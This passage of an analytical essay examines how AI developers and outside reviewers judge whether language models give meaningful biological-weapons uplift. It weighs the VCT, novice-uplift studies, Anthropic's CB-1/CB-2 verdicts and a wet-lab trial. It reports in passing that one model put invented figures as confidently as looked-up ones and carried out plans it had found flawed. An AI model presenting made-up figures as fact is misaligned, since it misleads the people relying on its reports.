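All three tests concern laboratory troubleshooting. In the first row, the "experts" are virologists answering questions in their own fields. In the second, they are people with at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant subject and some hands-on experience. A developer that raises the alarm when a model beats experts on any test would do so for o4-mini, but one that waits until the model beats them on every test would not.

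### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

None of these scores shows what a novice could do with the model. In February 2026, Scale AI, an American AI company, and SecureBio published a study that tried to find out. Their study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks, all done on a computer ("in silico").

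The study had two groups of participants. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, worked through six sets of questions over two months, including 60 questions from the VCT. They alternated between working with and without models, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people, with science or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience, did longer coding exercises. Each typically did one exercise, with or without models.

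Participants with models could use several at once and check them against each other. The main models were o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the researchers added Claude Opus 4 halfway through. Participants without models had to avoid even the AI summaries in search results, as in OpenAI's 2024 study.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a ratio of roughly 3.5. Starting from 5%, the ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%, so the models more than doubled the novices' accuracy even at the low end.

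On the VCT, novices' accuracy rose from 5.1% without models to 27.7% with them, an uplift ratio of 5.4. The ratio is this large partly because SecureBio had removed every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, so novices with only a web browser were bound to do badly. If the test had kept those questions, the control group would have scored higher, leaving less room for improvement. The finding that models can answer questions non-experts cannot answer through web searches is still important, but the ratio does not apply to virology in general.

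Novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had an expert baseline. They scored 27.7% on the VCT, against the experts' 22.2%, and 41.3% against 31.0% on a similar test about handling human pathogens. They scored lower than the experts on a test of general molecular biology, 25.3% against 32.5%.

Those comparisons are weaker than the one between the two groups of novices. Two participants attempted each of the 60 VCT questions. If the answers divided evenly, novices with models got about 17 of 60 right, and novices without them got about three of 60. A gap that wide would rarely occur by chance. But the 27.7% score of the novices with models, based on about 60 answers, has a rough 95% interval from 16% to 39%, which includes the experts' 22.2%. The experts' scores on the other two tests also fall within the novices' intervals. The true uncertainty is larger,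 because all the answers came from the same ten people. Zhang and colleagues have strong evidence that the models helped novices, but much weaker evidence that the models made them better than virologists.

Novices had up to 90 minutes for each VCT question, while the experts had at most 30. Nobody measured how experts would do with the models.

Novices showed no benefit from using models on a long, multi-step virology exercise. Those without models scored 58.2% and those with models 53.4%, a difference too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so people only had to interpret it, not find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. The exercise doesn't show that models are useless for long tasks, but it does illustrate that their benefit depends on what the control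 group starts with.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices using them. On LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology research questions, models alone scored 60.5%, while novices using them scored 42.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to people using the models poorly, and found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

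Novices outscored the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, by 27.8% to 21.1%. That exception is doubtful because a few participants found some of the questions published in full online and the researchers stopped collecting data early.

The study's claim about safeguards also needs care. In the abstract, 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information. The main text describes them as giving no indication of difficulty, which would include anyone who didn't mention it. Many of the questions were also about ordinary laboratory methods that a model has no reason to refuse.

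### Which score a threshold about novices needs

The VCT now has results for novices without a model, novices with one, virologists, and models alone.

| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% |
| Virologists, in their own fields | 22.1% |
| Novices with models from the first half of 2025 | 27.7% |
| o3 alone (April 2025) | 43.8% |
| Latest models alone (May 2026) | 55–61% |

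OpenAI's High threshold concerns "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice. The gap between the first row and the third, about 23 points, measures that directly. The virologists' score isn't part of the calculation, but it shows how large the gain was, since novices went from far below a specialist's level to about that level. However, a model could greatly help novices without bringing them near an expert's level, or outscore every expert and be no use to someone who cannot describe the problem.

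Using the model's own score is a reasonable alternative. VCT questions are already written out, so a novice who pasted each one into o3 and copied the answer would score about what o3 scores. People who got only 27.7% were not using all the help available, and an attacker with months to practise might use more of it. The study's models are also out of date. Nobody has published a comparable trial with the models that score 55% to 61%, and it would be surprising if they helped novices less.

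In a laboratory, though, the novice has to come up with the question, which means noticing that something went wrong, working out which details matter and describing them. On those grounds, the model's own score overestimates what a novice can do with its help.

Which score a developer should use depends on what it is trying to show. To show that a model has crossed a threshold, it needs evidence that novices actually improve, so it should use the score of novices working with the model. To show that the model hasn't crossed it, the developer should worry about the most capable user it can plausibly imagine, so the model's own score is safer to use. A low score would be reassuring, but the latest models no longer score low.

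The definition of a novice also matters. The ten people who took the VCT mostly had no technical training in biology, and some of the study's participants had experience of testing AI models. OpenAI defines a novice as someone with a "basic relevant technical background". Someone with a biology degree might start above 5.1%, which would shrink the ratio, but might also be better at spotting a model's mistakes and finish well above 27.7%. The study does not show which effect would be larger.

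### What the scores leave out

The case for treating VCT scores as a warning rests on how few people could do this work before. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that high barriers to entry kept the number of people with powerful dual-use knowledge small, and that public AI models now risk turning amateurs into capable threat actors. SecureBio adds that the test's questions cover the problems virologists think people are most likely to fail at without experienced guidance. If a lack of expert advice was the main obstacle, models have reduced it.

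SecureBio concedes that asking a good troubleshooting question already takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the same AI models can get a beginner far enough to run into problems that need troubleshooting. It also says the VCT doesn't measure hazardousness as such, since scientists use every technique in it daily for beneficial research.

Ho and Berg (2025) are more doubtful in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI. They looked at the biological tests of eight AI developers and rated the VCT well above the alternatives because it targets practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. They think ProtocolQA's artificial errors may not resemble real ones and that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Despite preferring the VCT, they are sceptical of inferring uplift from any question-and-answer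 test and, like OpenAI, think a low score is more informative than a high one.

They identify two obstacles that the tests mostly miss, because answering questions on a screen doesn't show that a person can overcome them. The first is physical skill, which people acquire by doing the work and often cannot put into words. The second is access to equipment, since a laboratory that can handle this work is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed.

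Ho and Berg don't think these objections settle the matter. Not all unwritten knowledge is manual skill, and a model that can explain what a blurry image means has captured some of it. Quite a lot of people also already have access to a laboratory. They conclude that existing tests do not provide strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in introducing stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because the tests could not rule this out. Quoting only half of this conclusion can make Ho and Berg appear to support either side.

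Novices may also fail to recognise bad advice. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who has interviewed veterans of Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that a user who needs a model's help won't know when the help is wrong. In the Scale AI study, novices who said they were 100% confident in an answer were right about 45% of the time with models and about 35% of the time without them. The models improved people's judgment of their own answers, but people who are wrong more than half the time when they feel certain would waste a lot of laboratory work. This could explain why the laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant effect.

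This is the best reason to think that VCT scores overstate the danger from complete beginners. It applies less to people with a few years of training, because they can check the advice. The rows above don't include this group.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's coloured zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, uses test results to place models in green, yellow or red zones. A model is in the green zone if its risk is manageable in routine use. A model in the yellow zone requires stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and developers must suspend development or deployment of a model in the red zone. "Yellow lines" and "red lines" separate the zones, and the yellow line serves as an early warning.

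In July 2025 the laboratory published results for 18 models from seven developers, none of them its own. It tested troubleshooting with BioLP-Bench and the multiple-choice ProtocolQA instead of the VCT, and its charts mark the expert score on each as a "threshold level for concern". It also calculated a "safety score" from a model's error rate on the two tests, so a model that understands less biology gets a higher safety score.

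The laboratory concluded that it could not rule out the yellow zone for most of the models in biology and chemistry, and that none had crossed a red line. That verdict cannot come from the expert scores alone, because only two of the 18 models beat the experts on BioLP-Bench and none did on ProtocolQA. On BioLP-Bench, o4-mini scored 45.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 44.6%, against the experts' 38.4%. On ProtocolQA, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 76.9%, against the experts' 79%.

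The wider verdict also draws on tests of hazardous knowledge. One is the biology part of the WMDP benchmark. Its expert baseline of 60.5% comes from just two specialists, who worked for up to a week without outside resources. Shanghai AI Lab says that further claims would need detailed threat modelling and more in-depth assessment, so it too relies on judgment rather than a formula.

The wording is close to that of the precautionary verdicts Anthropic and OpenAI reached in 2025. Google DeepMind was more definite, judging Gemini 3 Pro to be below its threshold.

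The two countries' verdicts on o4-mini seem to differ. In June 2025 OpenAI said that o3, the stronger model, was still below High. A month later the Shanghai laboratory highlighted o4-mini's score as a possible "concerning threshold crossing". Both can be right, because the laboratory's yellow line is only an early warning. The verdicts would contradict each other only if "yellow" meant the same as "High".

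The larger difference is that OpenAI and Anthropic change the safeguards on their own products when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Shanghai AI Laboratory was judging other organisations' models and could not require those organisations to do anything. Ho and Berg had found no public information on whether DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral ran biological risk tests at all, so an outside verdict was among the few available for those companies. DeepSeek-R1 was also already free to download, so "controlled deployment" is impossible for the copies people have.

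*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the laboratory's assessment in February 2026 for five kinds of risk, including cyber attacks and self-replication, but not for biological risk.

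## Anthropic's weapons-planning trials: from a multiplier to a verdict

Anthropic's threshold about people with basic technical backgrounds gives no number for how much help is too much. But in 2025 the company set numerical cut-offs for a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon with or without its model. It published them alongside the scores, so outsiders can check the verdict against the rule. A year later, its hardest verdict was about whether a model could replace a rare specialist for expert teams, which a multiplier does not measure.

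### The May 2025 trial

Anthropic describes the trial in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Two outside firms, SepalAI and Mercor, supplied the participants, whom the company calls novices. The participants worked in groups of 8 to 10 and had up to two days to draft a comprehensive acquisition plan. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Nobody did laboratory work. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric covering the key steps.

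The internet was the natural comparison in Anthropic's view because it was the "most easily accessible alternative" to an AI model.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only (control) | 25% ± 13% | | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 | 17 points |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 | 38 points |

An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, came out at 1.53 under the same rubric.

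Every participant's plan contained critical failures, including the plans written with Opus 4. The rubric gave credit for partly correct plans, so scores could still rise from 25% to 63%. If Anthropic had counted only plans free of critical failures, every group would have scored zero and the trial would have found no uplift.

### Where the cut-offs came from

Anthropic decided that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk and a ratio of 2.8 or less would mean acceptable risk. A ratio in between would be inconclusive. The company attributes both cut-offs to its "threat analysis", which it did not set out in the card. It says its best estimates of how test results translate into real-world uplift rely on a probabilistic model.

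Anthropic remarked that written plans are much weaker evidence than real attacks, which also require materials, persistence and hands-on skill, but it still adopted "a similar uplift threshold to be conservative". So the fivefold figure probably began as a multiplier for something in the real world, such as an attacker's chance of success, before Anthropic applied it to rubric scores.

An attacker's chance of success could easily rise fivefold, from 1% to 5%, but a score that starts at 25% can at most quadruple. A real attacker must also get through several stages in turn. Anterola and colleagues model a biological attack as six stages and multiply the chances of passing each one. If, for illustration, an AI model raised the chance of passing two of those stages from 25% to 63% and did nothing for the other four, the chance of completing all six would rise about sixfold. That is over Anthropic's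 cut-off, although the chance might still be tiny because the physical stages are so hard. Rubric scores aren't probabilities, so this example doesn't estimate Opus 4's real effect, but a 2.5-fold rise in score could correspond to a much larger or smaller rise in the real chance of success.

Ho and Berg complained that they could not tell where the cut-offs came from, and that Anthropic had published neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores. They accepted that details of a weapons-planning rubric might help an attacker. But publishing the range of possible scores would be harmless, and the range affects how readers should interpret every other figure.

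Easy items in the rubric lower the ratio. Suppose that 10 of the control group's 25 points came from basic steps that everyone got right. If Deloitte left those steps out, the scores would be 53 and 15, and the ratio for Opus 4 would rise from 2.5 to 3.5. The result would move from below the lower cut-off to well above it, with no change in the model or the plans. Without the rubric, outsiders can't tell how many points came from such basic steps.

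### A fivefold gain was impossible

In a trial whose control group scored 25%, a ratio of 5 would have required a score of 125%. Ho and Berg noticed this and acknowledged that the scale might go above 100%. If it was an ordinary percentage, the ratio could not have exceeded 4, even if every participant had produced a perfect plan.

Anthropic also gave an alternative to the fivefold ratio, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach, since adding 80 points to the control group's 25% gives 105%. The two criteria require the same score only if the control group scores 20%, when both require a perfect score with the model. Perhaps Anthropic expected its control group to score about 20%. With a lower control score the fivefold ratio is easier to meet, and with a higher one neither criterion can be met, so the alternative never makes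 the threshold easier to reach.

According to Anthropic's card, rule-in evaluations typically involve human uplift trials. This trial, however, could only clear a model or leave the question open, because the lower cut-off of 2.8 corresponded to a score of 70%, which participants could reach.

The ratio also depended heavily on the control group's score, which came from eight to ten people with a web browser and was very uncertain. If that score had been 12%, the bottom of its error bar, Opus 4's ratio would have been 5.25, above the upper cut-off. At 38%, the top of the bar, the ratio would have been 1.66, about the same as the figure Anthropic reported for Sonnet 4.

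### Why Opus 4 received stronger safeguards

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below 2.8, in the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a stronger set of safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic required them for models that reached the threshold it now calls CB-1. It released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections and Sonnet 4 with the weaker ASL-2 set.

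Anthropic said only that its tests had not ruled out the possibility that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice obtain a weapon. Citing the decision as proof that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, or the 2.53 multiplier as proof that it didn't, overstates the evidence.

The error bars may give some support to treating the two models differently, depending on what they measure. In its description of the trial, Anthropic does not specify whether the ± figures are the spread of individual scores or the uncertainty of the averages. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval runs from about 1.8 to 4 for Opus 4's ratio and from about 1.1 to 2.7 for Sonnet 4's. Only Sonnet 4's interval stays below 2.8, which fits the verdicts. If the figures are instead 95% intervals around the averages, Sonnet 4's ratio could be above 3, so the trial did not rule out a ratio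 above 2.8 for either model.

The other tests also separated the models, but less sharply than the verdicts did. In two long virology tasks that the models carried out on their own, a score below 50% ruled out the capability threshold and one above 80% ruled it in. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, in the middle zone that called for further evaluation. Anthropic correctly wrote that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold", but Opus 4 had received ASL-3 because the company couldn't rule out the capability threshold. Sonnet 4's scores on these two tasks didn't rule it out either, so by the same standard they would have called for ASL-3 as well.

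On the Virology Capabilities Test, both models also exceeded Anthropic's threshold, which was the virologists' average score of 22.1%. Sonnet 3.7 had exceeded it too, which led Anthropic to treat the test as saturated, or not hard enough to distinguish between newer models. A developer that applied ASL-3 whenever a model reached the threshold on any single test would have applied it to all three.

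Anthropic's overall judgment was still reasonable. Deloitte's specialists found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the acquisition pathway, while Sonnet 4 performed much like its predecessor. Opus 4 came out ahead in every comparison. The judgment is weakest on Sonnet 4, because participants in the planning trial used an early version that was "likely less capable" than the released one. Anthropic planned more testing but didn't expect it to change the verdict.

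### Stronger models with lower ratios

Later trials produced lower ratios. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that biologists with PhD-level training did 1.97 times as well with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In the trial for Claude Mythos Preview, a far more capable model announced in April 2026, experts scored 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without one, a ratio of about 1.7.

The figures fell from 2.53 to 1.97 to 1.7 over successive trials, but the participants and tasks also changed, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that each new Claude helped less than the last. The first trial used novices, while the later ones used experts, who know more to begin with. The task went from planning how to acquire a weapon to specialist virology, and then to scenarios for a biological catastrophe.

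| Trial | Participants | Without model | With model | Ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Novices | 0.25 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 4.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Experts | 0.37 | 0.64 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

The scores with a model are almost identical, so the ratio fell almost entirely because the control group scored higher. If Opus 4's participants had been compared with a control score of 0.37, their ratio would have been 1.70, the same as Sonnet 4's in 2025, when Anthropic decided that model did not need the stronger safeguards.

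The 2025 cut-offs would be useless for the later trial. With controls scoring 0.37, the ratio could not exceed 2.7, so even a model that led every expert to a perfect answer would fall in the range Anthropic had called acceptable. The difference in scores also fell, from 38 points to 27, so using it instead of the ratio doesn't make the trials comparable. A point on a task for experts may matter much more or much less than a point on a task for novices, and no choice of statistic can settle which.

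Even for Mythos Preview alone, the ratio depends on the trial. *Section 2*, a digest of that model's system card, gives figures for what appears to be a separate virology trial. Mythos Preview had the highest average score, 0.68, in an "agentic" set-up, in which a model works through steps more independently. The control group scored 0.27, so the ratio is about 2.5.

More usefully, the same digest reports that people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Because both groups did the same task, this is decent evidence that the newer model helped more. A plan with four critical failures would still fail, so an evaluator who counted only workable plans would see little or no progress, while one who counted errors would find about a third fewer.

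A better model can also score lower because of the grading rubric. On one of the long virology tasks, Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, scored 0.77, while the older Opus 4.7 scored 0.82. Anthropic did not regard the drop as a real loss of ability, explaining that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and often skipped small steps that earned points. That is probably right, but the score fell below the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable.

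### What experts did with Mythos 5

Mythos 5 is the restricted version of a model that Anthropic offers to the public, with extra safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic based its June verdict mainly on specialists' judgments and small exercises, and it did not specify a multiplier that would trigger the threshold.

In one exercise, five teams used a model to develop scenarios for a biological catastrophe. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but graders found critical gaps in all five plans. The description mentions no teams working without the model, so readers can't tell how many gaps a plan would have had without it, or whether a world-class specialist would have avoided them.

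A parallel chemistry exercise did have a control group, made up of three chemists who had only the internet, while seven others used the model. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the control group. It also reports that the model's output contained arithmetic errors and invented figures, which were worded as confidently as the figures it had looked up.

In a defensive exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a strategy for protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three were plant-disease specialists, including two world-leading experts on the disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

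Anthropic took this to suggest that access to Mythos 5 had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". Six teams are too few to be sure. If specialists and generalists were equally good with the model, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance, and they might occasionally do so even if specialists kept an advantage. Nobody tested the same people without the model, so the size of the gap it supposedly closed is unknown.

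The graders estimated that the work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. The teams did it in the equivalent of two working days, about 36 times as fast. If the graders meant one person's working days, the figure is about 18, because each team had two people. Anthropic had no control group to check the graders' estimates against. Even so, a developer with a cut-off of 5 for speed would have reached a far more alarming verdict than one with a cut-off of 5 for the quality of written plans.

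### Significant uplift without crossing CB-2

Anthropic concluded that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It expected the model to speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and to "materially increase their chances of success". It also concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

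The definition of CB-2 makes both statements possible. To cross this threshold, a model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. A well-resourced team with such a model could do everything from designing the weapon to deploying it without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. A model does not cross the threshold if it makes a capable team faster and more likely to succeed but the team still needs the specialist.

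Footnotes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) define most of the terms. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes. A "small number" of specialists could mean hundreds. "Otherwise" refers to a fixed baseline, a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. The weapons in question could have consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

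Anthropic adopted this definition on 26 May 2026, two weeks before publishing its verdict on Mythos 5. The verdict would have been much harder to defend under the previous wording.

| Version of the upper threshold | Who gets help | What the model must do | Does Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes | Substantially uplift them, for example by "substantially accelerating existing processes" | Arguably |
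| April 2026 (version 3.2) | Threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "Significantly help" them make and deploy weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Yes, read literally |
| From 26 May 2026 (version 3.3) | A well-resourced team | Substitute for a scarce world-leading specialist across the whole process | No, though near the border |

Critics can fairly object that Anthropic replaced a test of whether the model helps with a test of whether it replaces a specialist, just before releasing a model it believed would help. The danger to the public depends on how likely an attack is to succeed. If a model doubles an expert team's chance of success, the danger is the same whether the model replaced a specialist or made the existing members better.

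Anthropic has a good answer on the timing. When it conceded in April that the old wording fitted many existing models, it also said it would probably revise that wording. A developer can't use a threshold that almost every recent model crosses to decide when to do something new. The new wording is also stricter in one respect. Anterola and colleagues quote the April version as requiring damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, whereas comparable damage is now enough. These points don't answer the complaint about substance, because Anthropic could have kept "significantly help" and specified how much help counted as significant.

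The new definition of CB-2 describes an imagined team that is missing one specialist, but doesn't specify which one. Anthropic believes that replacing world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas", and treats this as insufficient because Mythos 5 cannot replace most forms of such expertise. But if the missing specialist's subject were one of those few areas, the team might need nothing more. Whether Mythos 5 crosses the line therefore depends on which expert the team lacks.

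Anthropic bases its verdict mainly on two weaknesses in Mythos 5. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new. Its strategic judgment was also poor, and it sometimes identified a flaw in a plan and carried the plan out anyway. The company added that models tend to do worse in real work than on tests, and that getting the best scientific results from them still takes considerable expertise. The point about expertise is weaker here than it would be for novices, because CB-2 is about teams with money and PhDs, who could hire someone skilled with language models.

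On the other side, Anthropic listed the crop exercise, specialists' reports that the model did work they would have taken to a consultant, and strong results in predicting how modified biological sequences behave. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the model's designs worked. Reasonable people could weigh this evidence either way, and Anthropic called the verdict "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

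How Anthropic handles doubt affects the verdict more than any single test does. For CB-1, the company finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has reached the threshold, so it treats Mythos 5 as having reached it and would need compelling evidence to do otherwise. It is also unsure about CB-2, but there it treats the model as below the threshold. If Anthropic applied its CB-1 rule to CB-2, and assumed that a model had crossed the threshold unless the evidence clearly showed otherwise, Mythos 5 would probably have been above it in June, even with the same results and definition.

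The verdict affected the public safeguards less than one might expect. For models above CB-2, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider set of uses. It took a similar step for Fable 5 anyway, adding filters that restrict advanced biology research and send such requests to a less capable model. Vetted researchers can apply for access to the full biological capabilities of Mythos 5.

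Declaring that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 would have meant admitting that Anthropic's security fell short of its own recommendation, although the company has never promised to meet that recommendation alone. Its policy recommends that the whole industry protect such models to roughly "SL4", the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, which should make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to succeed. Anthropic thinks a determined and sophisticated state could have "a significant chance" of accessing the model's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the model.

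### Verdicts since Mythos 5

Anthropic's later verdicts were similar. In July 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. On 1 September, it did the same for Claude Mythos 5.1. It held the CB-2 judgment "with some uncertainty" and gave the public version, Fable 5.1, the same biological safeguards as before.

Anthropic's wording on CB-1 became firmer in September, when it judged that the model "has CB-1 capabilities" and could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. In 2025 it had said only that it couldn't rule this out for Opus 4, and in June 2026 it was still "treating" Mythos 5 as though it had crossed the threshold. If the change of wording was deliberate, Anthropic has gone from being unable to rule out the capability to believing that a model has it.

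An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model was unlikely to cross CB-2 but criticised how Anthropic had reached that verdict. Most of the evidence came from specialists' subjective ratings, possibly from fewer than ten people. Only three had assessed the help with chemical weapons, so adding or removing one sceptical chemist could noticeably change the result.

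The reviewers also suspected that one automated test understated what the model could do. In a task about designing biological sequences, people had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on its use of tools and an allowance of one million tokens (the word fragments that models process). The reviewers estimated that the human budget was 2 to 10 times the model's. At their prices of $50 for the tokens and $150 to $250 an hour for a scientist, it would be 6 to 15 times the model's, before counting the model's computing equipment. A well-funded attacker would have no reason to stop at $50. If the score rises substantially with a larger budget, Anthropic's figure measures what the model can do cheaply, and is the wrong one to use for a threshold about teams with millions of dollars.

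Anthropic gave outside organisations a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess other risks, such as the model acting without human direction, but it disclosed no comparable outside assessment for chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers wanted a third party to see the unpublished evidence and state its own conclusion. Everyone who has seen all the evidence for the CB-2 verdict either works for Anthropic or was hired by it to run the tests.

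## The 2025 laboratory trial with novices: no effect, a small effect or the wrong endpoint

Unlike Anthropic's planning trials, the 2025 trial required laboratory work. Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had 153 people with minimal laboratory experience work in a laboratory for eight weeks that summer. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that 5.2% of the people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

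This surprised many people, because models had been doing well on biology tests. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, said those test results were the reason for running the trial. OpenAI's o3 was beating virologists at troubleshooting questions, but it was unclear whether a model could help novices do bench work they couldn't otherwise do. On computer-based tasks, models from the same period multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16.

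### Who took part and what they did

Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects and about a third from other sciences, engineering or mathematics. Those who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100. The participants were therefore quite different from the English and film graduates who took the Virology Capabilities Test for Scale AI. The biology students in the trial probably fit OpenAI's definition of a novice, which requires a technical background that humanities students probably lack.

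Everyone worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions. The control group could search the web and read forums, but could not post questions, send emails or use any AI tool. The other group had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without safety filters, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 in the last few weeks. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group.

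A control group with no AI is close to OpenAI's baseline, the tools available in 2021. Such a control group is little use to a developer whose threshold concerns marginal risk, because the trial did not compare one model with another that was already public.

The trial had five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. A warm-up task tested how accurately participants could measure tiny volumes of liquid, and a final task involved measuring RNA. Together, the tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it. The scientists who graded the results did not know who had used a model.

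The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Completing all three core tasks therefore did not show that someone could set up a laboratory or make a dangerous virus. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped pay for the trial and had one representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over its design.

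### The primary endpoint and the single tasks

Active Site chose completion of all three core tasks as its primary endpoint before the trial began. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three, as did five of the 76 without. The uplift ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On most of the individual tasks, the group with models did somewhat better.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Uplift ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
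|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.76 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.19 |
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.33 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.29 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, even though Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests. The cell culture result comes close, and the verdict on it depends on which participants are counted. The main analysis included all 153 people and treated those who dropped out as failures. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, and the p-value falls to 0.025.

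The larger group is the safer choice, since people may drop out because they are doing badly, and excluding them can upset the balance created by random assignment. The smaller group may better represent determined attackers, who would not drop out. Hong and colleagues planned both analyses in advance. They did not correct for multiple comparisons because, they argued, each task tests a separate skill. If they had divided the significance cut-off by four, the number of single-task outcomes they had planned to test, neither cell-culture result would have been significant. OpenAI did correct for multiple comparisons in 2024, and this made an otherwise significant accuracy result non-significant.

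People with access to models also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average in the eight-week trial, and they typically needed three attempts instead of four.

People with models also got further on the tasks they didn't finish. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's own summary for general readers, reports that the model group did better at 16 of 17 steps. The paper counts 22 steps, and the model group did better at 21. In both, the exception is the last step of molecular cloning.

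The 16 out of 17 result would be overwhelming evidence only if the steps were independent. They aren't, because the same people did all the steps and nobody can reach the fourth step of a task without passing the third. A few able people in the model group could therefore put it ahead at every step of a task. Hong and colleagues also analyzed each task separately, counting each person once according to how far they got. These analyses put the probability that models helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, which is suggestive but far from certain.

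The result for virus production also depends on the choice of marker. Ten people in each group reached the intermediate milestone that Active Site had named in advance. The later step-by-step analysis used an easier marker, and the model group did better on it.

Active Site also lowered the yield required for success at virus production to a fifth of the original figure, after the laboratory work ended but before anyone knew which results came from which group. The researchers had given participants too little material to make the original target realistic. The change looks reasonable, and they could not have used it to favour either group deliberately. But it affects the primary endpoint, and the published counts do not show how many of the nine people would have passed under the old rule.

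### Why three tasks together leave so little power

A participant had to succeed at all three core tasks to complete the set, so the chance of doing so was a product of the chances for each task. Two of the tasks turned out to be very hard, which made that product tiny.

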